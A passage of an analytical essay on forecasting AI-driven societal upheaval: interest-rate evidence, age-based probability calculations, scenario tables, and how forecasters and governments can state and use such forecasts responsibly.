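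The institute suggested AI as a possible cause, but it is unlikely to be the only one, because the decline began in early 2023, when few employers could have replaced an office worker with a chatbot. The shortfall is also only about 1 percent of all American jobs. These figures are consistent with AI having started to affect hiring without yet changing how most people work. That fits the normal-technology view, but it would also fit the early years of a much larger change.

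### What do investors expect?

Financial markets offer a way to check what people believe when they have money at stake. Chow and colleagues argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer later, they have less reason to save now. The same is true if they expect AI to kill everyone. In either case lenders would demand higher rates. A simple version of the theory is

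*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *δ* is zero and *γ* is 1, then 2 percent growth gives a 3 percent interest rate, and 30 percent growth gives a 31 percent rate.

In an online essay that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. To support this reasoning, they showed that countries with higher real rates tended to grow faster afterward.

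The argument from low interest rates is stronger against a near-certain upheaval than against a moderately likely one. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that, well before a 30-year bond matures, AI will have killed everyone or made them so rich that the payment hardly matters. They would then pay 20 percent less for the bond, which raises its yearly return by only about 0.75 percentage points. An 80 percent chance would raise it by about 5.5 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider an upheaval likely within 30 years, but the effect of a one-in-five chance could easily go unnoticed among the other influences on interest rates.

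*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring more of the same goods, or new ones. People who expected doctors to sell an extra 30 years of healthy life in 2050 might save more to buy it, which would lower interest rates.

Later tests found that interest rates moved in the opposite direction to the one the simple theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

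Taken at face value, the simple theory implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited wealth, by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for good news about AI to make investors expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations: the gains from AI may go mainly to rich people who save a lot, or investors may think AI will make it easier for the government to pay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favors the explanation about government debt, partly because expected inflation also fell around the releases.

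Interest rates have still risen overall. Many estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020, and some economists credit AI. But in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in the natural rate in the three days around each piece of AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise, and they called the rest a puzzle.

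Federal Reserve officials also disagree about which way AI will move interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor, expects AI to raise the natural rate because companies will borrow to invest and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, the chair, thinks AI will hold down prices, which would allow lower rates for some time. A Reuters columnist suggested that long-term bonds may finally be starting to reflect AI spending.

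If experts disagree about whether AI raises or lowers interest rates, nobody can use those rates to predict when an upheaval will come. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it. This weakens the claim that investors have dismissed transformative AI, but it does not show that they expect it. Investors can also be wrong, and a 30-year bond sold today matures in 2056, well before the median person alive today is expected to die.

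### Two readings of history

Fisher and Severini divide the people in this debate into "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, make long-range forecasts but expect progress to slow. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully make such forecasts.

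They argue that the camps disagree less about the technology than about history, especially about whether new ideas will appear faster than new obstacles. Progress accelerates if they do and stagnates if obstacles multiply faster. The same evidence can support either view. A skeptic can take the halving of research productivity every 13 years as a sign that obstacles are multiplying faster. A transformationalist can reply that growth continued throughout because societies kept adding researchers, and that AI will now add far more.

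Kapoor and colleagues expect both rapid progress in AI and persistent obstacles to its use. They think many AI company leaders see only the progress, while people who want to protect existing institutions see only the obstacles.

Fisher and Severini think the underlying questions, including whether a machine can be intelligent, can't be settled by scientific proof. That may be true of the philosophical question, but a forecaster doesn't need to answer it. The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program could be enough for understanding. Someone who agrees with him can accept that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while denying that it understood the proof. An employer deciding whether to hire a mathematician would care mainly about the proof.

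Acemoglu's doubts about AI's abilities remain more plausible. He argued that where nobody has good information about the desired outcome, AI will learn by copying people and so will not surpass them. A computer can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct, but people may well lack such good information when managing a company or raising a child, so the proofs do not settle how capable AI can become at those tasks.

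Views of history also affect how far ahead people are willing to look. Acemoglu forecast only ten years ahead. When asked to describe 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor declined, comparing the task to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their caution is reasonable, but it leaves open how likely an upheaval is by 2073. Skeptics who predict a slowdown over that period, such as Modis, must claim to know as much about the distant future as the transformationalists they criticize.

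## How likely is upheaval within the lifetime of someone alive today?

Under middle-of-the-range assumptions, an American born now has about an even chance of living through a society-shaking change, and a 70-year-old has about a one-in-twelve chance. Under other defensible assumptions, the newborn's chance ranges from 8 to 82 percent. Several inputs are guesses, so each one is listed below with its effect on the result.

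### From dates to ages

The calculation starts with the spring 2026 forecast from LEAP, the monthly expert panel. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the Forecasting Research Institute's dates imply a 25 percent chance of it by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying each by 80 percent gives overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

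A person's chance of seeing AGI is then a sum over future years *t*:

sum of (chance that AGI arrives in year *t*) × (chance that the person is alive in year *t*)

The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives the second factor, based on American death rates in 2023. The table below combines men and women and spreads the probability of AGI evenly between the panel's dates.

| Age now | Alive in 2039 | Alive in 2050 | Alive in 2065 | Alive in 2100 | Chance of seeing AGI |
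|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 64% | 16% | Under 1% | 0% | 25% |
| 40 | 96% | 88% | 63% | 0% | 57% |
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 46% | 75% |
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 71% | 77% |

The 70-year-old's chance of being alive averages 84 percent over the years to 2039, 39 percent from 2039 to 2050, and 3 percent from 2050 to 2065. AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each period, so the 70-year-old's chance of living to see it is 0.2 × (0.84 + 0.39 + 0.03), or about 25 percent.

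Americans live longer than the world average, so these figures are a little high for most people. But death rates will probably fall, especially if AI improves quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 now. Longer lives would matter most to people in middle age. They would make less difference to newborns, whose chance of seeing AGI by 2100 would rise only from 77 to 80 percent even if all of them survived until then.

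### From AGI to upheaval

AGI's effects on society may come much later than AGI itself or turn out to be modest, so the calculation has to include a possible delay and the probability that the effects are large.

Ten years is a plausible middle value for the delay. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives a 50 percent chance to a central scenario in which AI does half of all knowledge jobs less than ten years after AGI. Factory motors took four decades to spread, but the panel's definition of AGI requires it to be on sale already, so part of the usual wait would be over. A ten-year delay lowers the 70-year-old's chance from 25 to 11 percent, but the newborn's only from 77 to 74 percent.

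The chance of large effects is harder to estimate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected the US economy to be growing by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, and the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with only about half of that fall due to AI. The United States has had similar growth and participation rates before, so these changes would be smaller than an industrial revolution.

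Karger and colleagues also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor. Society-shaking change could happen without explosive growth, so someone who accepts their estimate should put the chance of an upheaval above 50 percent. Using 60 percent gives their view more weight than the economists' view but still takes both into account. With that value and the ten-year delay, the chance of living through an upheaval caused by AI is 6 percent at age 70, 28 percent at 40, 42 percent at 10 and 44 percent at birth.

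The near-term part of this result may be too low, because the panel gave a much higher estimate when asked a more direct question. Experts gave an average 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI's impact will reach level 9 or 10 on the Technological Richter Scale, where level 9 includes the Industrial Revolution. The calculation above gives less than 4 percent by the same year. Some experts may have given AI a high rating before its effects on daily life were complete, which could explain part of the gap. But if the 35 percent is right, a 70-year-old has about a 29 percent chance of seeing such an impact by 2040. The newborn's 44 percent is easier to reconcile with the panel's answer because it covers six more decades.

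### Adding other technologies

Biotechnology, energy or weapons could also cause an upheaval. Suppose that during a newborn's lifetime biotechnology has a 10 percent chance of doing so, and energy and weapons have 5 percent each. If all the routes were independent, the chance of at least one upheaval would be

1 − (0.56 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 55 percent

The total depends on the four chances and on how likely the upheavals are to happen together. It would stay at 44 percent if the other technologies caused upheavals only in futures where AI did too, and it would be 64 percent if no two of the four upheavals could happen together.

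The routes are unlikely to be independent, because AI could speed up the others. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but 1.65 million if it is slow. If biotechnology has a 20 percent chance of causing an upheaval in futures where AI also causes one, those futures account for 8.8 points of biotechnology's 10 percent chance (0.44 × 20). Biotechnology then adds only 1.2 points to the total chance of upheaval, compared with 5.6 if it were independent of AI.

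A nuclear war might destroy the laboratories and chip factories that AI depends on, so upheaval from AI would be less likely in futures with such a war. Slow regulators or a long depression could hold back every peaceful technology at once.

A simpler question is how likely the other technologies are to cause an upheaval if AI does not. The historical counts averaged one upheaval every 250 years or every 5,000 years, depending on the period, and an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 lies between these rates. Including this chance adds about 4 percentage points for a newborn and brings the totals for the four ages to 8, 31, 46 and 49 percent.

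### A skeptic and a 2027 forecaster

A skeptic could start from Lawfare's observation that surveyed AI researchers did not put the chance of full labor automation at 50 percent until the 2100s (2116 in the 2023 survey). The skeptic could then assume a 40-year delay, as with factory motors, a 30 percent chance that the effects are large, and the lowest historical rate for other technologies. This combination is harsh, partly because full automation of labor is a higher bar than AGI and the researchers' later survey moved the date to 2098.

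Forecasters at the other extreme expect AI to take over its own research in 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance, with a midpoint of 50 percent, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their August forecasts suggest values for later years. In those, Brendan Halstead gave an 80 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, and Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive before October 2070. These forecasts are for an easier milestone, but the group made them before moving its dates earlier. The remaining assumptions are a two-year delay and a 90 percent chance of large effects.

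| | Skeptic | LEAP panel | 2027 forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Chance of AGI | 50% by 2116, rising evenly | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, 80% by 2100 | 50% by the end of 2027, 80% by the end of 2034, 90% by 2070 |
| Delay before effects | 40 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Chance that effects are large | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Other technologies, yearly chance | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
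| **Chance of upheaval** | | | |
| By the end of 2036 | Under 1% | 1% | 72% |
| In the lifetime of someone aged 70 | Under 1% | 8% | 68% |
| Aged 40 | 2% | 31% | 79% |
| Aged 10 | 6% | 46% | 82% |
| Aged 0 | 8% | 49% | 82% |

Under all three sets of inputs, a child is more likely than a 70-year-old to live through an upheaval, AI accounts for most of a newborn's chance, and an upheaval is neither certain nor impossible. The claim that an upheaval is more likely than not within a lifetime is much less secure. It holds at every age under the 2027 forecaster's inputs, is in doubt even for a newborn under the panel's, and is false under the skeptic's.

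The skeptic and the 2027 forecaster differ on every input, so this table cannot show which disagreement matters most. The next table starts from the panel's inputs and changes one input at a time, first to the skeptic's value and then to the 2027 forecaster's.

| Input changed | Aged 70 (8% before the change) | Newborn (49% before the change) |
|---|---|---|
| AGI dates | 4% or 34% | 29% or 57% |
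| Delay | 2% or 15% | 38% or 50% |
| Chance that effects are large | 5% or 11% | 28% or 69% |
| Other technologies | 7% or 8% | 45% or 49% |

The date of AGI matters most in a forecast for a 70-year-old, but for a newborn the most important question is whether AGI would have large effects at all. Experts also seem to disagree most about that question. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI will improve.

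### Why the newborn's answer is steadier

A change in a technology's expected date can move most of the probability into or out of a ten-year period, but it moves little out of an eighty-year one. In an extreme example, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. Someone born in 1988 would be 22 at the first date and 52 at the second, so they could expect to live to see AGI under either prediction, while someone who was 50 in 1988 would have to live to 102 to reach the later date.

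Recent revisions have been smaller but more frequent. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later around the end of 2025 and earlier again within three months. Changes like these can largely determine a forecast for 2036. With the panel's inputs, shortening the delay from ten years to five raises the chance of upheaval by the end of 2036 from 1 to 6 percent, while the newborn's chance of seeing it stays at about 49 percent.

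Governments and companies could also deliberately slow AI development, which the 2027 forecaster's inputs assume won't happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project itself has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. If such a policy delayed every date in those inputs by 13 years, the chance of upheaval by the end of 2036 would fall from 72 to 1 percent. The 70-year-old's chance would fall from 68 to 34 percent, but the newborn's only from 82 to 81 percent. A slowdown could reduce the newborn's chance further if people used the time to make AI's effects gentler.

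A newborn's chance of seeing upheaval changes little when only the forecast dates move, but it ranges from 8 to 82 percent across the three sets, which differ on how likely AGI is this century and whether it would transform society. A steady estimate can also be wrong for a long time. Forecasters have often put human-level AI about 20 years away, and anyone who believed them in 1965 would have expected nearly every baby born that year to see it by age 20.

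## What makes a forecast of upheaval responsible?

A responsible forecaster of upheaval says what might happen, by when, and how likely it is, and gives readers enough information to act on the forecast now and check it later. This matters because people act on forecasts, and their actions can change what happens.

Moore's law is the best-known forecast that helped to fulfil itself. In 1994 the main American association of chipmakers used it as the baseline for an industry roadmap, so that equipment makers, chip designers and investors could plan for the same pace. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's remark that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knows that it will fall behind if it doesn't keep pace. Despite this planning, physical limits caused processor speeds to stall in the mid-2000s.

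Fisher and Severini worry about a race to build AGI because fear of a rival can have the same effect as a shared plan.

Some forecasts prompt people to prevent what was predicted. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs surely prevented some failures. But countries that had spent far less also had few problems, so nobody can say how much of the warning was a false alarm.

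In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that forecasters can, in principle, allow for the way people react to a published forecast. Suppose an accident has a 60 percent chance if nobody publishes a warning, and every 10 points in the published forecast lower the real chance by 5 points. Publishing 60 percent would lower the real chance to 30 percent and make the forecast wrong, while publishing 40 percent would lower it to 40 percent and make the forecast right. In practice, nobody knows how strongly readers will react. The accurate forecast also omits the most useful fact, that the chance is 60 percent if nobody acts. It is better to publish that figure and state the condition.

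### Forecasts that raise money

A forecast can also attract the money a technology needs. Borup, Brown and colleagues helped to establish the study of such effects in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarizes their argument that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to arrive.

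*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how a loose promise by researchers can lead to more specific requirements and then to a funded project. After several rounds, the technology may come closer to the promise. But expectations can also collapse suddenly and later return almost unchanged.

When a promised technology fails, the failure can hurt people who never made the promise. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) study hopes for transplanting animal organs into people and note that failed promises in medical biotechnology have severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries. They recommend looking "at" the future rather than into it, by asking how people use a prediction today to gather resources and coordinate work.

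*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to AI, arguing that promises of breakthroughs, revenue and geopolitical dominance speed up funding even while the advances remain theoretical. Some of the revenue has since arrived. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. But AGI has not arrived, and companies are still raising money by promising it.

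People on several sides of the debate have something to gain. Fisher and Severini quote the AI investor Marc Andreessen, who accused some people who warn about AI of hoping to profit from rules that would keep out new competitors. Andreessen's own investments could lose value if governments regulate AI strictly. A motive is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In Todd's comparison of recent AI forecasts, company leaders did best despite their strong financial motives.

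### False alarms and missed warnings

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports that the number of American radiologists grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and that there is still a shortage. If medical students had taken Hinton's advice, the shortage would be worse, and it would take a long time to fix because American radiologists train for nine or ten years after college.

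Missing a real warning could do far more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues give the usual argument for preparing early for AGI. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will merely have hired experts and built testing centers sooner than necessary.

Responsible forecasts also include the case against early preparation. Rules written too early can favor large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. Taken to an extreme, the argument for early preparation would justify almost any spending on any possible catastrophe.

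A simple calculation can show whether a forecast justifies a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs *C* whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss of *L* if it does. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of the event is greater than *C*/*L*. Spending $1 billion to prevent a $50 billion loss makes sense if the chance is above 2 percent, while spending $30 billion to prevent the same loss requires a chance above 60 percent. A 30 percent forecast therefore justifies the $1 billion precaution but not the $30 billion one.

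### Rewriting a loose claim

The broad claim that "AI will change everything within our lifetimes" is too vague to score or to weigh against the cost of a precaution. A forecaster could define "change everything" as a change in how most people live and work at least as large as the one industrialization brought to Britain between 1760 and 1900, and name a panel of 15 economic historians to decide by majority vote whether it had happened. "Within our lifetimes" could mean by the end of 2073, because the median person alive today is expected to live another 47 years.

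The probability can come from the middle set of inputs used earlier to estimate people's chances at different ages: the LEAP panel's dates for AGI, a ten-year delay before its main effects, and a 60 percent chance that the effects are large enough. AGI would have to arrive by 2063 for its effects to come by 2073. The panel's dates imply a 57 percent chance of that, and multiplying by 60 percent gives 34 percent. The skeptic's inputs give 1 percent and the 2027 forecaster's give 81 percent. Publishing this range shows readers how much the answer depends on the assumptions, though it isn't a confidence interval.

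Readers also need to know the forecast's reference class. Past revolutions of this size imply a 1 to 17 percent chance of another within 47 years, from any technology, depending on the period counted. The 34 percent forecast is at least twice as high, so it depends on believing that AI is unusually promising.

Policy could change the answer considerably. The panel's experts presumably allowed for some regulation when they gave their dates, but the 2027 forecaster's 81 percent is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. If governments delayed AGI 13 years longer than the panel expected, the central figure would fall from 34 to 24 percent.

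A forecaster might include a story in which AI agents take over office work in the 2030s and robots follow. They should clearly label it as one possible path, preferably in the title, because many readers took the year in AI 2027's title for a prediction.

The forecaster should also disclose any shares, employer, funder or political campaign that could benefit from the forecast. Tests of AI need similar disclosures. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test that appears in many AI forecasts, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote its problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results.

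Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They also disclose that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their report, directed by human researchers who checked the facts. Readers may reasonably consider this when judging the report's recommendations about those companies, though it doesn't make the report wrong.

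The same inputs show which events should change the forecast. The 34 percent estimate should rise to about 60 percent if AGI has arrived by 2035, and fall to 28 percent if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2039. Thirteen years without AGI would lower the estimate by only six points, so nobody could learn much about the forecaster's skill by waiting. The forecaster should therefore also publish shorter-term forecasts that depend on the same reasoning, such as the share of work hours in which people will use AI in 2030.

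Regular updates are useful even before anyone can score a forecast, because they show how the estimate has changed. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion.

The complete forecast might read:

> There is a 34 percent chance that, at the end of 2073, most of a panel of 15 economic historians will agree that AI has changed how most people live and work at least as much as industrialization changed life in Britain between 1760 and 1900. Other plausible assumptions give 1 to 81 percent. The estimate combines the LEAP panel's dates for AGI with a ten-year delay and a 60 percent chance that the effects are this large. Past industrial and agricultural revolutions suggest 1 to 17 percent for all technologies together.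 The chance falls to 24 percent if governments delay AGI by 13 years more than the LEAP panel expected, and to 28 percent if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2039. It rises to about 60 percent if AGI arrives by 2035. The forecaster owns no shares in AI companies and will publish a new estimate every January with scores for shorter-term forecasts.

Few newspapers would print all of that. A fair headline would be "One-in-three chance that AI transforms society by 2073", which keeps the probability and the date.

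### Forecasters who do some of this

The AI Futures Project follows much of this practice. In its August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues published separate forecasts from three named people, giving the dates by which each saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's dates ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. Each forecaster also chose how to weight three methods. The group has promised regular updates and has scored the predictions in AI 2027 against events.

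The August dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Readers who think governments may slow the companies down have to adjust the dates themselves. The dates are also for automated programming at a leading AI company, which could come long before most people's lives change. And the group openly campaigns for policies to slow AI, so it has an interest in how readers react.

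The Forecasting Research Institute defines its questions better and plans to score the answers. But its medians combine forecasts from hundreds of experts who reasoned in different ways, so a reader has no single model to inspect.

AI Forecast Ledger grades other people's forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled 5 of 11 and marked only one correct, a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The low score is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions. It also grades them only as hits or misses, so the grades don't show whether someone who gave a 30 percent chance was well calibrated.

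AI Forecast Ledger's treatment of Hinton shows why forecasters should write their own resolution criteria. In the quotation on the site, Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists, but the site grades him on whether AI had displaced them by about 2021. AI could outperform radiologists at reading scans while hospitals still hired more of them, so the growing workforce refutes his advice more clearly than it refutes his prediction. The site also uses two AI models to check verdicts. One is Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, and Musk is among the people the site grades, though it marked his forecast as a miss.

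### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Another is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

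Forecasts of extinction from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that such forecasts don't provide one.

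A common reply is that every decision implies some odds, whether or not anyone writes them down. If a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would certainly prevent a $50 billion loss, it is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 2 percent. Even calling a risk "negligible" implies a low probability. One of the essay's readers similarly asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, its authors could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

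This reply is right, but it proves less than it seems to. A government's refusal to take a precaution shows at most that it puts the odds below some limit, and only if it had no other reason to refuse, such as doubts that the precaution would work or that its costs were fair. The need to decide also doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. The disagreement matters when it affects the decision. A precaution worth taking at a 0.1 percent risk of extinction makes sense at both groups' medians. One that requires a 2 percent risk makes sense at the experts' median but not at the superforecasters', so neither median alone is enough to justify it to the public.

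Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't reveal who overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

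That number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the luck in most outcomes would affect both equally and cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every question had a true probability below 1 percent. A tournament could ask 1,000 questions about rare events, but it still couldn't show that skill at predicting earthquakes or coups carries over to predicting extinction. The objection about the lack of similar events therefore still holds.

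Their essay is about extinction, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, especially as a guide to less drastic policies. Society-shaking change falls between the two because it has happened before, but too rarely to give a reliable base rate. A forecast like the 34 percent one can justify a cheap precaution, but a government would need much stronger evidence to ban a technology.

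### Planning without knowing the date

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Forecasters can help by asking conditional questions, such as how likely an event would be if a new law passed. An official who knows only that the event has a 20 percent chance of happening has little idea whether the law would reduce that chance to 10 percent or only to 19.

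They also think different policies should depend on different evidence. Security measures should take effect when an AI first shows a dangerous ability, before anyone sells that AI. Governments should support research continuously, since stopping and starting wastes years of training and construction. Programs for displaced workers can start after actual job losses, but governments need to set them up in advance.

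Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people who expect AGI late reconsider: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first sign is hard to apply because they don't say what success rate they mean. METR's November time horizon of up to 27 hours was for a 50 percent success rate. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, at that rate in about May 2027, and later at an 80 percent success rate. The second sign is hard to apply because the evidence is mostly private company data.

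They advise against tying such signs to automatic responses, because it is hard to know in advance what a new ability will mean. That is sensible, but a government that decides case by case can keep putting the decision off. It could commit to a public review within, say, 60 days of each sign, without deciding the outcome in advance.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a more formal version of this approach, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). A planner uses a computer to test several policies in a very large number of possible futures. The planner looks for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, rather than the best policy for the most likely future. A common measure is regret, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any of the policies could have achieved there. The planner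 then studies the futures in which the chosen policy fails and tries to improve it. The method reduces the need for exact probabilities, but someone still has to decide which futures to include.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will cause. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans for decades before chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, but could still switch to other propellants. Suburbs built around cars are much harder to change. A partial solution is to prefer technologies and policies that people can reverse cheaply, particularly when forecasters disagree about their effects.

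### Watching continuously

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report for US defense and intelligence agencies, proposed a continuously updated forecasting system. Its committee worried that existing forecasts came mostly from Western, English-speaking experts over 40, and wanted the new system to include younger people and other languages. The committee also wanted the system to track unlikely technologies that would have large effects.

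The committee distinguished between a vague vision, such as the end of gasoline cars, and a signpost, a specific event that would make the vision more likely. Its example of a signpost was a commercially available battery that beats gasoline on energy per kilogram, energy per liter and price per unit of energy. No such battery exists, and gasoline still stores about 40 times as much energy per kilogram as batteries do. Yet more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrid. Someone waiting for that signpost would have missed the change, so forecasters should track several signs, including sales as well as engineering progress.

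The National Research Council examined three existing forecasting systems, and none met all its requirements. Delta Scan, a British government project, collected the views of more than 250 experts but offered only one vision of the future and updated it slowly. It forecast that radio tags would "probably be widely used" by 2015 and make mislaid objects "a thing of the past". TechCast, a website with about 100 experts, updated its forecasts with every new answer but didn't publish the signs that readers should watch for. X2, run by the Institute for the Future, gathered 262 forecasts through workshops, games and online discussion but didn't specifically ask experts for dates.

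The committee wanted to judge forecasts by the value of their insights instead of by how many came true. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster is useful even though the disaster never happens. But a forecaster who is always wrong can also claim to have offered valuable insights. Scoring clear, short-range forecasts makes that excuse harder to use.

### A choice that suits early and late dates

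Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for sudden job losses from AI. It could wait, build a system that can quickly pay unemployment benefits to millions of people, or immediately start retraining workers on a large scale. The numbers in this example are invented. The system takes five years and $5 billion to build, then costs $200 million a year to maintain. Retraining costs $10 billion a year. If the losses come before either program is ready, late payments cause $60 billion of harm, and the government then builds the system anyway. The table gives total costs from 2027, in billions of dollars, ignoring inflation and interest.

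| Choice | Job losses in 2032 | Job losses in 2055 | No sudden losses by 2073 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 65 | 65 | 0 | 59 |
| Build the payment system | 6 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Start mass retraining | 50 | 280 | 460 | 460 |

Building the system is the cheapest choice for both the early date and the late one. If the losses never come, the government regrets spending $14 billion, far less than the largest regret from either alternative. Retraining does badly partly because it is expensive and partly because the government has to pay for it every year until the losses arrive.

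A skeptic who puts the chance of sudden losses at 1 percent would object to spending $14 billion on the system for that reason alone, but could support it if it helped enough in ordinary recessions. When the pandemic began in 2020, many American states took weeks to pay unemployment benefits, partly because their computers were old. If faster payments prevented $4 billion of harm in each recession, and four recessions came before 2073, the system would prevent $16 billion of harm, which is more than it would cost.

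The government probably can't rely on five years' warning, because AI's time horizons are doubling every few months. If it could, waiting would be a better choice, since it could put off building the system until the system was needed.
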